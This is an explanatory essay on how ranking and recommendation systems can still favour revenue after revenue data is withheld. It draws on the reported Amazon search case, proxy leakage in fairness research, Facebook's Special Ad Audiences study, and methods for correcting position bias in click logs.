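Amazon reportedly kept profit out of the inputs to its product search model, then brought it in through the launch test. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019), based on interviews with former executives and people who had worked on the project.

For more than a decade, Amazon's search mainly showed the most relevant and best-selling products. It was run by A9, a team in California that for years had its own chief executive. Retail executives in Seattle often pressed A9 to rank their products higher, and the managers of Amazon's own brands were especially persistent. These managers pointed out that supermarkets and drugstores also promote their own brands. A9 executives replied that doing the same would conflict with the company's principle of putting customers first. A9 later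 began reporting to the head of the retail business.

Amazon's search algorithm used more than 100 variables, such as shipping speed, buyers' ratings and recent sales. The retail executives wanted to add contribution profit, which is what remains from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. Amazon designs its own brands to be more profitable than competing products, since it controls the manufacturing and cuts out intermediaries. Amazon's lawyers rejected the idea. One person familiar with the discussions said the lawyers pointed to the €2.42 billion fine European regulators had given Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

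Executives then looked for a way to account for profit without making it an input to the algorithm, and decided to use it in the tests that judged the algorithm. Engineers tried each proposed variable for weeks on a subset of shoppers and compared the results with a control group, using measures such as unit sales and the value of orders. In late 2018, according to these people, Amazon changed the system to favour more profitable items, and profit now appeared beside the other measures on the engineers' dashboard. To calculate it, the engineers had to import contribution profit for every item sold, which meant extracting shipping information from Amazon's warehouses.

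One person who worked on the project said that the new variables would essentially become "proxies" for profit. They would correlate with higher profit for Amazon, though an outside observer might not be able to tell, and they could also be good for customers. A person involved said that A9 had since added variables that raised the profit measure in tests, but declined to name them. The same person said that a review committee had sent engineers back when a proposed variable lowered that measure. New variables also had to improve other measures, such as unit sales. Under a rule like this, engineers can propose whatever seems useful without looking for proxies, and the committee's rejections will still leave a set of variables that favours profit.

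Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said that it had considered long-term profitability for many years and looked at how deploying an algorithm would affect it, but did not base decisions on that measure alone. It also said that it had recently made same-day items easier to find, even though this hurt profitability.

Amazon's denial and the insiders' account are largely compatible. The insiders agreed that profit had never been one of the ranking variables, and Amazon agreed that it looked at profit in tests. They disagreed about whether looking at profit in tests was a significant change and how much the profit measure counted. Inspecting the list of ranking variables could not have settled either question, because both sides said profit was not on it.

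The Wall Street Journal's sources were anonymous, some of them had opposed the project, and the detail about the review committee comes from one person. The people who worked on the change did not know how much it had helped Amazon's own brands, and it could have helped other companies' products that earned Amazon more. The case is fairly good evidence that a company that rejects profit as an input can still end up selecting for profit, but we cannot tell from it how much shoppers lost.

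### Later evidence from litigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. The less redacted complaint that the FTC (2023) filed that November quotes many internal documents. Its clearest example of selection by profit concerns advertising. Amazon called advertisements "defects" if they had little or no relevance to a search, such as a Los Angeles Lakers shirt shown to someone searching for a Seahawks shirt. According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more defects. Amazon's experiments showed that advertising still raised total profit when the defect rate went up, and the company increased the number of advertisements. Executives considered guardrails to protect shoppers but consistently rejected them.

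An internal study quoted in the complaint found that more advertising lowered purchase rates and led more people to abandon their searches, but that advertising revenue vastly outweighed these harms in the short term. If the FTC describes the study correctly, profit and user value moved in opposite directions, as in the calculation with ρ = −0.5. But the study concerned advertisements, so it is weaker evidence about the ordinary ranking.

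The complaint also describes a conflict over a box of expert recommendations, which originally showed the products that other websites rated best. After Amazon bought the doorbell maker Ring, Ring's employees complained that the box recommended competing doorbells. The head of search objected to anything that seemed to "stack the deck in our favor", but lost. Amazon blocked certain competing products from the box. In categories where it sold its own product, it showed the box only if the experts' choice included that product. A search for tablets would show the box only if the experts had chosen a Kindle. This was a hand-written rule, so withholding revenue signals from the recommender would not have affected it.

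These passages support the Journal's picture of a search team under pressure from the rest of the company, but they do not confirm its central claim. When the FTC announced the lawsuit, it accused Amazon of biasing search results towards its own products over ones Amazon knew were better. However, the complaint's section on those products covers recommendation boxes and does not mention a profit measure in tests of the ordinary ranking.

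Amazon told Fortune (2023) that the FTC's narrative was "grossly misleading and taken out of context". A federal judge, John Chun, let the case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 he partly granted the FTC's request for sanctions against Amazon over lost or destroyed evidence, according to MLex's *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon* (2026), though his order is under seal. The non-jury trial should start on 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026), but the two sides have disagreed about whether to keep to a late March start (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). No court has yet ruled on whether the complaint's account of Amazon's search is accurate.

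## Features that stand in for the missing revenue data

If a booking site deletes its commission column but its model still optimizes for user value plus commission, the model scores each hotel as if it paid the average commission of hotels with the same features. The remaining bias therefore depends on how well those features predict commission. Discrimination researchers know this problem well, because lenders, employers and advertisers have often tried to make a model fair by hiding race or gender from it.

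### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. It guarantees that two people who differ only in the hidden attribute get the same score, but two groups can still get different average scores because other inputs can carry the same information.

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They warn that months or years of online activity may reveal which group a person belongs to, even if no single record does. For example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from Facebook's data would almost certainly not hide which men are gay. Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree found in 2009 that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends helped predict his own. Dwork and colleagues add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows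 it exists.

Later papers agree. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls unawareness ineffective for this reason and notes that the encoding can be a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or a combination, such as a browsing history. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient.

### How commission differs from race or gender

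Redundant encoding is a statistical problem, so it affects commission as much as race. But commission, unlike race, is a property of items. A given traveller may appear in a model's data a few times a year and a given hotel in thousands of searches, so the model has far more opportunity to learn what the hotel is worth to the site.

A deployer such as a booking site collects the commissions and knows each one exactly, so it can find proxies for revenue by comparing its features with its accounts. Lenders checking for proxies for race rarely know their customers' race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, notes that they usually have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses, and that this makes proxies harder to detect.

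The deployer sets or negotiates commission, so it partly decides how well other features predict it, whereas nobody can choose how strongly a surname predicts race. If a marketplace charges a different rate for each product category, the category predicts the rate perfectly. There is no difference in commission for any feature to predict if the marketplace charges every seller the same fixed sum per sale.

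Gillis (2022) draws a distinction in *The Input Fallacy* that helps show when proxies matter. A lender's model may use race only because race correlates with something the model cannot see, such as wealth, in which case better data on wealth makes race less useful. But if the hidden attribute itself affects the outcome, better data only helps the model infer it. The second case applies to commission whenever the ranker's target includes it, so adding features tends to leak more information about commission.

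### Measuring the leak

Deleting the commission column replaces the bias term λm (commission times its weight in the target) with λE[m | X], its average among items with the same remaining features X. A standard identity splits the variance of commission into a part that the features predict and a part that they do not:

Var(m) = Var(E[m | X]) + E[Var(m | X)]

The predictable share, Var(E[m | X]) / Var(m), is R². Taking square roots gives the typical size of the bias term after the deletion:

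standard deviation of λE[m | X] = √R² × standard deviation of λm

If the remaining features predict the withheld revenue with an R² of even 0.25, the bias term keeps half of its original standard deviation. It keeps 71 percent at an R² of 0.5 and 90 percent at 0.81. To cut the standard deviation by 90 percent, a site would have to reduce R² to 0.01.

In the two-hotel example, suppose the site lists equal numbers of chain and independent hotels and hides the brand from the model, but the other features identify a hotel's type correctly 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that the model still estimates both user values correctly. A hotel that looks like part of the chain then has an expected commission of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18, and one that looks independent has an expected commission of 12. With λ = 1, the chain hotel scores 50 + 18 = 68 and the independent hotel scores 56 + 12 = 68, so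 they tie.

The original commissions are 5 above or below their mean of 15, and the expected commissions are 3 above or below it, so R² is 9/25, or 0.36, and √R² is 0.6.

Any improvement in the guessing puts the chain first again. At 90 percent accuracy, the expected commissions are 19 and 11, and the chain wins by 69 to 67. This happens only when the model classifies both hotels correctly from their features, which is 81 percent of such pairs if the errors are independent. In the other pairs, the model misclassifies at least one hotel, and the independent hotel wins. Withholding the revenue data then makes the favouritism less accurate, because it benefits hotels that look like high payers, including some that are not.

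A deployer can estimate R² by training a separate model to predict commission from all the ranker's inputs. The deployer needs to test this model on new searches that return hotels from the model's training data, because a live ranker mostly ranks hotels it has already seen. Testing only on unfamiliar hotels would miss whatever the ranker has learned about individual hotels.

### Item identifiers and other close proxies

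The most complete proxy is often the item's identifier. In the standard formulation that Chen and colleagues give, a recommender takes a user and an item as input and predicts how the user will respond. If each hotel has a fixed commission, the identifier determines it, so predicting commission from the model's inputs can give an R² of 1 even if the model has no other information about the hotel.

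Recommenders usually turn each identifier into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts separately for each item. A simple version computes the score of item i for user u as

score = bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here pᵤ and qᵢ are the embeddings of the user and the item, and bᵢ is one extra number for the item. If training minimises squared errors without further constraints, it adjusts bᵢ until the item's average score equals its average target. If the target includes a commission of 20, the average score includes it too, even if the commission column is deleted.

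The only obstacle is noise. If a hotel's recorded outcomes have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 100 records will typically be off by about 5, which makes the 10-point gap between the two hotels less clear but doesn't hide it. With 10,000 records, the error is about 0.5. A new hotel has no records, so the model has to rely on the hotel's other features at first.

Removing the identifiers may not help much, because a combination of ordinary features can still identify an item. A city probably has only one hotel with 1,243 reviews, an average rating of 8.7 and a location 1.2 kilometres from the station. A flexible model can learn what such a combination is worth, though less reliably than from an identifier, because the number of reviews keeps changing.

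A product's brand and seller can also stand in for missing revenue data. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an audit of Amazon's recommendations, found that Amazon offered about 158,000 products of its own under 45 brands and was the only seller of all of them. A model with no ownership field could recognise all of these products from the 45 brand names. The seller field is less precise, because Amazon also sells other companies' goods.

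The delivery method can also be a proxy for revenue. Dash and colleagues mention that Amazon has a special relationship with the sellers whose orders it fulfils. These sellers pay Amazon for storage and shipping as well as for the sale, so a field that shows who delivers the parcel helps indicate what Amazon earns.

Price alone can stand in for revenue if commission is a percentage of the price. Suppose rates vary between 10 and 20 percent. A room that costs 200 then brings in at least 20, and one that costs 80 brings in at most 16. A model given only each room's price band, cheap or expensive, can rank the two by commission.

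Guests and shoppers have good reasons to care about brand, delivery and price, so these proxies for revenue are hard to give up. A site could, however, delete an internal supplier code with little harm to anyone.

### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A housing discrimination lawsuit gave researchers a chance to test the effect of withholding inputs from a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. In March 2019, Facebook settled the case by agreeing to offer a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, employment and credit advertisements. The modified tool ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and the "interested in" field. Otherwise it worked like the original, so comparing the two shows roughly what removing those inputs achieved.

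Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include gender and age. They gave each list to both tools and asked for the smallest possible audience, 1 percent of US users. Then they showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search page and used Facebook's reports to see who had received it.

A list of women produced a Lookalike audience that was 96.1 percent women and a Special Ad audience that was 91.2 percent women. A list of men produced audiences that were over 99 percent and over 95 percent men. Switching from an all-male to an all-female list raised the share of women by about 95 percentage points with the original Lookalike tool and about 86 points with the modified Special Ad tool. Deleting gender and the other fields removed only around a tenth of the effect.

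The results for age were similar. With a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools reached people with an average age of 21.9. With a list of people over 65, both averages were between 57 and 63.

Facebook did not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how many people from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina were in each audience. The Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained 62.3 percent of the Black list and 12.3 percent of the white list, compared with 61.0 and 16.0 percent for the original tool. The researchers call these results only suggestive, because they did not know the race of most people in the audiences.

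The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters at Facebook's own email domain, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they ran a job advertisement to a Special Ad audience built from those users, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of those reached in the Special Ad audience built from the email addresses and 15 percent in the one built from phone numbers.

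The study is strong evidence that a large system can recover an attribute it isn't given, but its conditions favoured recovery. The tool's task was to find people similar to those on a list, and when the list was all female, gender was the most obvious similarity. The study is therefore much better evidence about a ranker whose target still includes revenue, such as hotel commission, than about one whose target excludes it.

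A later stage of Facebook's system added its own skew, which even a neutral audience tool would not have prevented. Sapiezynski and colleagues aimed different ads at the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. The people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were 72 percent women, while those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were 66 percent men.

A June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta, Facebook's parent company, to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements by the end of that year. The department alleged that the tool's algorithm discriminated by race and sex, among other characteristics. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* quotes Meta vice president Roy Austin confirming that the company had discontinued the tool.

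The Justice Department also required Meta to build a replacement system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it. The system is meant to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Regulators had moved from a rule about inputs to one about outcomes in less than four years.

### A simulated lender

Gillis tested withholding on a hypothetical mortgage lender. The simulation used real mortgage applications from the Boston area, each with more than 40 variables, and added simulated defaults. The lender's model learned from 2,000 applicants and then predicted default risk for another 2,000.

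To find out what such a model could recover, Gillis tried to predict two protected attributes from the other variables. Gillis measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a prediction ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status.

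If two groups are equally large and their predicted scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.84 corresponds to classifying about 76 percent of cases correctly, and 0.9 to about 82 percent. These figures are high enough to matter in the hotel example, where the chain and the independent tied at 80 percent. Gillis considers the results a lower bound because the variables were mostly traditional, and modern lenders may also have data on shopping and phone use.

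Gillis then removed race and the ten variables that correlated most with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction occurred because the model had less information about everyone, so all its predictions moved closer together. Since the defaults were simulated, the size of the gap does not describe any real lender. The predictions of age and marital status are more informative here because the data recorded those attributes.

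Hiding an attribute can even make things worse. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an earlier simulation by Gillis and Jann Spiess, found that restricting a lender's inputs could increase price differences between groups. This can happen if the hidden attribute helps the model interpret another input. Suppose discrimination in admissions keeps some able minority students out of college. A model that includes race can then learn that not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for minority applicants, whereas a model without race has to interpret it the same way for everyone. Similarly, a hotel ranker might need commission data to recognise that some hotels got past bookings because they paid for their position.

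### Deleting the proxies too

Another option is to delete the proxies as well. In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a legal defence for lenders whose models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected groups, but it dropped the provision from its 2020 final rule. Gillis objects that most of the inputs lenders use correlate with some protected attribute, so applying this condition strictly would leave little to predict with.

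Checking features one at a time can also miss the leak. Suppose chain hotels pay a commission of 20 in cities and 10 on the coast, while independents pay 10 in cities and 20 on the coast, with equal numbers of all four kinds. Neither brand nor location predicts commission alone, but together they determine it.

Average measures can fail to detect even a single revealing feature. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, created an artificial feature that revealed group membership only within a narrow range of its values. At the strongest setting, 91 percent of the people in the most revealing range belonged to the group, against 20 percent overall. The feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, so it would have looked harmless by either measure.

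Sharma's alternative measures how far the most revealing range of a feature's values shifts the odds of group membership. If the odds in that range are at least B times the overall odds, the feature counts as a proxy. Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration and leaves the choice to the user. For a group that makes up half the population, B = 19 means that at least 95 percent of those in the range must belong to the group.

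In the hotel example, this threshold would be too lenient. Features that identify a hotel's type with 90 percent accuracy multiply the odds by only 9, so they would pass, even though they are accurate enough to put the chain first. A site that tests for commission proxies should base its threshold on the weight on commission and typical differences in user value.

Sharma also measured how much deleting a proxy worsens predictions, using 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for one racial category, whose members were 11.7 percent of the population but about 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

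Sharma kept the feature but added a correction to each person's value, which a second model calculated from the other features. Training penalised this second model both for allowing a revealing range of values to remain and for making large corrections. In one version, the group's share in the most revealing range fell to 16 percent, while education kept about three quarters of its contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise worked much worse, because the feature no longer improved the predictions at all once the noise had reduced the share to about 15 percent.

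The results suggest that a site can make a single proxy much less revealing with modest drawbacks. But the method treats one feature at a time, and its corrections depend on what the other features together reveal about the group. A ranker that receives all the features could still combine them. For commission, the relevant measure is how well the whole set predicts it (the R²), which this method does not limit.

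### Concept erasure and adversarial training

Concept erasure tries to remove a signal from all the features at once, or from the embeddings inside a model. A simple linear version starts by calculating the covariance of each feature with commission. If c is the list of these covariances and x is an item's list of features, the erased features are

x′ = x − c (c · x) / (c · c)

This subtracts the part of x that points along c. Each feature then has zero covariance with commission, so no weighted sum of the features can predict commission better than its average does.

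Suppose commission has a correlation of 0.4 with price and 0.3 with star rating, and price and star rating are uncorrelated. Measured in standard deviations, c is (0.4, 0.3), and a linear prediction from both features has an R² of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Take a hotel that is 0.8 standard deviations above average in price and 0.6 above in stars. After erasure, its features are (0, 0), the same as an average hotel's. The site has removed half of the original bias term, but its model can no longer distinguish a fairly expensive, fairly luxurious hotel from an average one.

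Linear erasure can leave a signal that a nonlinear model can recover. In the example with cities and coasts, neither brand nor location alone correlates with commission, so c is zero and erasure changes nothing. A neural network could still learn how brand and location combine and recover every commission exactly.

Adversarial training can catch such combinations. It trains a second model, the adversary, to predict commission from the ranker's internal representation of each item. The ranker's loss falls when the ranker predicts its own target well and rises when the adversary predicts commission well. Training alternates between the two models until, ideally, the adversary does no better than guessing the average commission.

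If an adversary fails to predict commission from the ranker's representation, that proves only that this particular model could not find the signal. A deployer should therefore freeze the ranker after training and train a new, more powerful model to predict commission from the same representation. If the ranker's target still includes commission, one part of the loss rewards the information that the other part penalises, and how much of the signal survives depends on their relative weights.

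All these methods should use the actual commissions. An outside auditor may have only estimates, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be independent of an estimated attribute without being independent of the true one. Suppose a site has four equally large groups of hotels, in which 95, 55, 45 and 5 percent pay a high commission. An auditor guesses "high" for the first two groups and "low" for the others. If the site gives good scores to the first and third groups, half of the hotels in each guessed category get a good score, so the ranking looks fair to the auditor. But 70 percent of the hotels with good scores pay a high commission, compared with 30 percent of the others.

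Even perfect erasure limits how well a score can track user value if better hotels tend to pay more commission. Let ρ be the correlation between user value and commission. A score uncorrelated with commission can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with user value, however good the data and the model are. With ρ = 0.3 the limit is 0.95, so little is lost, but with ρ = 0.6 it is 0.8.

Part of this loss comes from overcorrection. If better hotels pay higher commissions, a ranking by user value alone will also tend to put high-commission hotels near the top. That ranking is not self-serving, because commission did not cause the order. Complete erasure would remove this harmless correlation too, and would push good hotels down the list because hotels like them pay well.

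## Labels recorded under earlier self-serving rankings

Removing commission and its proxies from a model's features does not change its labels. If a booking site collected its click records while commission still influenced the ranking, a model trained only to predict clicks can learn the old favouritism from those records, even without revenue data.

Suppose, this time, that guests like the chain hotel and the independent equally, and click on either one 10 percent of the time when they see it. They see the hotel in first place in 90 percent of searches and the hotel in second place in 30 percent. The old ranking used commission and put the chain first in 80 percent of searches. The site's log then shows these click rates:

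chain: (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) × 10% = 7.8%

independent: (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) × 10% = 4.2%

The site now deletes the commission feature and trains a new model to predict clicks. As long as the remaining features distinguish the two hotels, the model predicts click rates of 7.8 percent for the chain and 4.2 percent for the independent, so it always ranks the chain first. In the next log, the click rates are 9 percent for the chain and 3 percent for the independent. A team that compared the model's ranking with the new clicks would conclude that the model was right.

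Even if the independent were slightly better than the chain, its rate in both logs would still be lower. To match the chain's rate in the first log, the independent would need clicks from 18.6 percent of the guests who saw it, nearly twice the share who click on the chain when they see it. It would need 30 percent to match the chain's rate in the second log.

### Position bias, exposure bias and feedback loops

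Position bias is users' tendency to click on items near the top of a list regardless of their merit. Chen and colleagues say this happens because many people look only at the first few results, and because people trust the site to put good results first and so may overrate them. Exposure bias arises because users can respond only to items that the site shows them, so a missing click may mean that a guest disliked a hotel or never saw it. Some researchers call exposure bias "previous model bias" because the previous ranking model decides what users see.

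Ordinary logs cannot show how strong position bias is, because good hotels also tend to be near the top. Expedia ran an experiment that put hotels in random order in about 30 percent of the searches in its data from November 2012 to June 2013. In those searches, the link between a hotel's position and its clicks reflects position alone, as *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) explains.

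Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of the random searches. Moving a hotel from the middle to the top of a list of average length (26 hotels) raised its click rate by 1.82 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 4.39 percent. It raised the chance of a booking by about 0.1 percentage points, or 38 percent of the average. These effects are large, though smaller than in the two-hotel example, where a hotel loses two thirds of its clicks when it is placed second.

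The effect also varied between hotels. With other attributes at their average, each step up the list added 0.19 points to the click rate of a cheap hotel (10th percentile of price) but less than 0.07 points to that of an expensive one (90th percentile). Hotels with more general appeal also gained more. If a site moves cheap, attractive hotels down the list to make room for high-commission ones, the demoted hotels therefore lose more recorded clicks than other hotels would.

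*The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu's earlier analysis of the Expedia experiment, found that position affects which hotels people click on but not whether they book once they have clicked. If this holds generally, position distorts bookings per click less than it distorts clicks, which makes bookings per click a better label. In the example, if 5 percent of clicks at each hotel lead to a booking, the log will show 5 percent for both, despite their different click rates. But this label doesn't measure whether guests want to click on a hotel, and it can't be calculated for a hotel without clicks.

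The logs become the next model's training data, creating a feedback loop that can strengthen or weaken the old bias, depending on how the site turns scores into a ranking. Sites normally sort by score, which strengthens the bias because even a small lead in recorded clicks puts the chain first every time. The bias would weaken if the site instead put each hotel first in proportion to its share of recorded clicks. The chain had 65 percent of the clicks in the first log, so it would come first in 65 percent of searches. After the next round, this would fall to 57.5 percent, and the distance from 50 percent would continue to halve with each round.

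There is little field evidence on such loops. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, describe a large test at a North American retailer in which a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products even more, so sales became less diverse overall. They reviewed 123 papers and found that studies with users or live tests were very rare, so the evidence that loops amplify bias comes mostly from simulations. The mechanism is simple enough that it probably operates on many sites, but the size of its effect on any given site is uncertain.

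Companies still train ranking models on logs without correcting for bias. *MELODI* (2026) presents an industrial ranking model trained on logged purchases, and states that the model does not correct for exposure and position bias and can perpetuate both. On a site like the one the Danish competition authority studied, a model trained this way would learn mainly from clicks on hotels that had paid for a better position.

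### Inverse propensity weighting

A site that knows how likely guests are to see each place can correct its log. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as 1 divided by the probability that a guest sees the place where it occurred. A click in second place counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33, because for every guest who saw the hotel there and clicked, more than two others would have clicked if they had looked. For 1,000 searches under the old ranking, the calculation is:

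| Hotel and place | Searches | Recorded clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first | 800 | 72 | 1/0.9 | 80 |
| Chain, second | 200 | 6 | 1/0.3 | 20 |
| Independent, first | 200 | 18 | 1/0.9 | 20 |
| Independent, second | 800 | 24 | 1/0.3 | 80 |

Each hotel ends up with 100 weighted clicks, which restores the true rate of 10 percent. The method works because the viewing probability cancels out. If guests see an item with probability p and click on it with probability r when they see it, the average weighted click is p × r × (1/p) = r.

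Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proved a version of this result for whole rankings. Their method uses only the clicks, so it doesn't need to determine whether a guest disliked an unclicked hotel or missed it. It also doesn't require the old ranking to have varied. If the chain had always been first, its 90 clicks and the independent's 30 would still both become 100. Accidental clicks add error to the estimates, but with enough data the method still finds the best ranking, as long as people are more likely to click on a relevant result they see than on an irrelevant one.

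Joachims and colleagues also tested whether more data could replace the correction. They simulated clicks on web search results that human judges had already rated. A model trained on the raw clicks hardly improved as the data grew, while the weighted model approached the quality of one trained on the judges' ratings. A large site therefore cannot expect the volume of its logs to remove the bias left by earlier rankings.

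A live test on a search engine for scientific articles mixed results from two rankers in one list and compared how many clicks each ranker's results received. The weighted model won 95 comparisons against the unweighted one, lost 60 and tied 102. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48.

Li tried a related correction on Tripadvisor's hotel ranking. A traveller who clicks on the fifth hotel has probably seen the first four, but may not have seen the sixth. Li therefore kept unclicked hotels below the last click in proportion to the estimated chance that the traveller had seen them, and dropped the rest from the training data. In a two-week live test, clicks rose by 1.5 percent. Keeping a flat 80 percent of those hotels brought no gain, so the improvement came from estimating what travellers had seen.

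### Limits of the correction

Sites have to estimate the viewing probabilities. Joachims and colleagues did so by swapping the top result, for one week, with one from a random place among the first 21. If moving the chain from first to second place lowers its click rate from 9 to 3 percent, guests see second place a third as often. The site needs only these ratios, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the order. On the article search engine, the lowest estimated viewing probability was about 0.12 times that of first place.

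Underestimating how often guests see second place can do more harm than overestimating it. If the site believes that guests see it 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30, the corrected rates are 9 percent for the chain and 6 for the independent. Some of the old bias remains, but less than before. If the site believes 15 percent, the corrected rates are 12 and 18, and it favours the independent for no reason. Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations, where overestimating small probabilities was tolerable but underestimating them could do harm.

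A single set of probabilities also treats all users alike, although some travellers scroll much further than others. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming an "average" user. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) estimates a separate probability for each item at each moment, which suits a site with temporary promotions. Both refinements require estimating more quantities.

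Weighting clicks cannot help a hotel that guests could not see. If a low commission kept it out of the results entirely, it has no clicks to weight. The proof by Joachims and colleagues requires every relevant item to have a nonzero chance of being seen.

Hotels that guests rarely see cause a milder version of the problem. If guests see a hotel in 1 percent of searches, each click on it counts as 100, so a few chance clicks can change its estimate a lot. The variance of one weighted click record is r/p − r². For a hotel with r = 10 percent, this is about 0.1 in first place and about 10 when guests see it in 1 percent of searches, so the site needs roughly 99 times as many searches for an equally precise estimate.

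The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum for the probabilities. It improved results on small data sets in simulations by Joachims and colleagues. But with a minimum of 10 percent, the rarely seen hotel's estimate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Clipping therefore brings back part of the old bias against hotels that the old ranking placed low.

Withholding commission can itself interfere with the correction for position. Many companies train a model that separates the effect of an item's position on clicks from the item's appeal, then rank by appeal alone. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove that this works only if the same items, or items with similar features, have appeared in different positions. If the chain hotel was always first and the independent always second, click rates of 9 and 3 percent could be due to a difference in position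 or in the hotels' appeal.

They also show that the split can go wrong when the old ranking used information about users' preferences that the new model lacks, for instance through an undocumented business rule. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model had only 100 of them. The new model misjudged the effect of position, and the error grew as the old ranking became less random.

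Withholding commission creates this situation if commission is correlated with some part of a hotel's appeal that the other features miss. Suppose hotels with dated rooms tend to pay for better positions, and no other feature shows the state of the rooms. Hotels in the top positions then get fewer clicks than their other features would suggest. The model therefore underestimates the effect of position, corrects too little and leaves some of the old bias in place. This problem does not arise if commission has no such link to appeal.

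The best public test on real search logs is *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024). It compared several corrections with uncorrected training, using data on 1.2 billion searches released by the Chinese search engine Baidu. The logs showed strong position bias, and the corrections made click predictions more accurate, but they improved rankings little or not at all, as judged by human experts. When the researchers trained language models from scratch, weighting lowered the best method's quality score from 8.48 to 7.45. An old keyword-matching formula outscored all the click-trained models.

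One possible explanation is that the experts valued different things from Baidu's users. Another is that Baidu's existing ranking may have been too good to leave much room for improvement. A hotel ranking distorted by commission might leave more room, but nobody has shown this on public data. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that researchers usually test corrections on logs from weak rankings, in which position has little to do with relevance, whereas real sites have strong rankings. Its method also corrects the clicks that engineers use to choose between model settings. Without this step, a team could train a model on corrected clicks and then reject it because it ranked results differently from the old system.

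### Randomised exposure

Showing items in random order in some searches solves several of these problems. In the example, each hotel would come first half the time, so guests would see each in 60 percent of the random searches and click on it in 6 percent. The raw rates are lower than 10 percent, but they are equal, so the site can rank the hotels correctly without knowing any viewing probabilities. The site can also use the random searches to estimate the viewing probabilities, correct the rest of the log with them, and test new models fairly. A hotel that the old ranking never showed gets some clicks if the site includes it in the shuffle.

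Small differences take many searches to detect. If guests click on the independent 12 percent of the time when they see it and on the chain 10 percent of the time, the click rates in the random searches will be 7.2 and 6 percent. The site needs about 3,400 random searches before this gap reaches two standard errors, which may take a day for a popular destination and years for a small town.

Chen and colleagues say that showing results in random order harms the user's experience and the company's profit, since a random list is usually worse than a ranked one. Swapping a single pair of results does less harm than shuffling everything. The deployer may also recover some of the lost profit by using the random data to design better rankings. Greminger used the random searches to estimate how travellers look for hotels, then simulated rankings designed for revenue, for bookings and for consumer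 welfare. Each improved all three outcomes compared with both random order and Expedia's own ranking.

Outside researchers rarely have such data. One exception is KuaiRand, a public set of recommendation logs with randomly inserted items, which *When Category Means Move* (2026) audits. Public data sets like Amazon's record only what users interacted with, so *LoopMemGR* (2026) had to simulate what the site might have shown them. An auditor with only purchase records cannot tell whether shoppers rejected a product or never saw it.

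### When the label itself is wrong

Weighting and randomisation correct how a site records an outcome, but they don't help if the site has chosen the wrong outcome to predict. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used software to select patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

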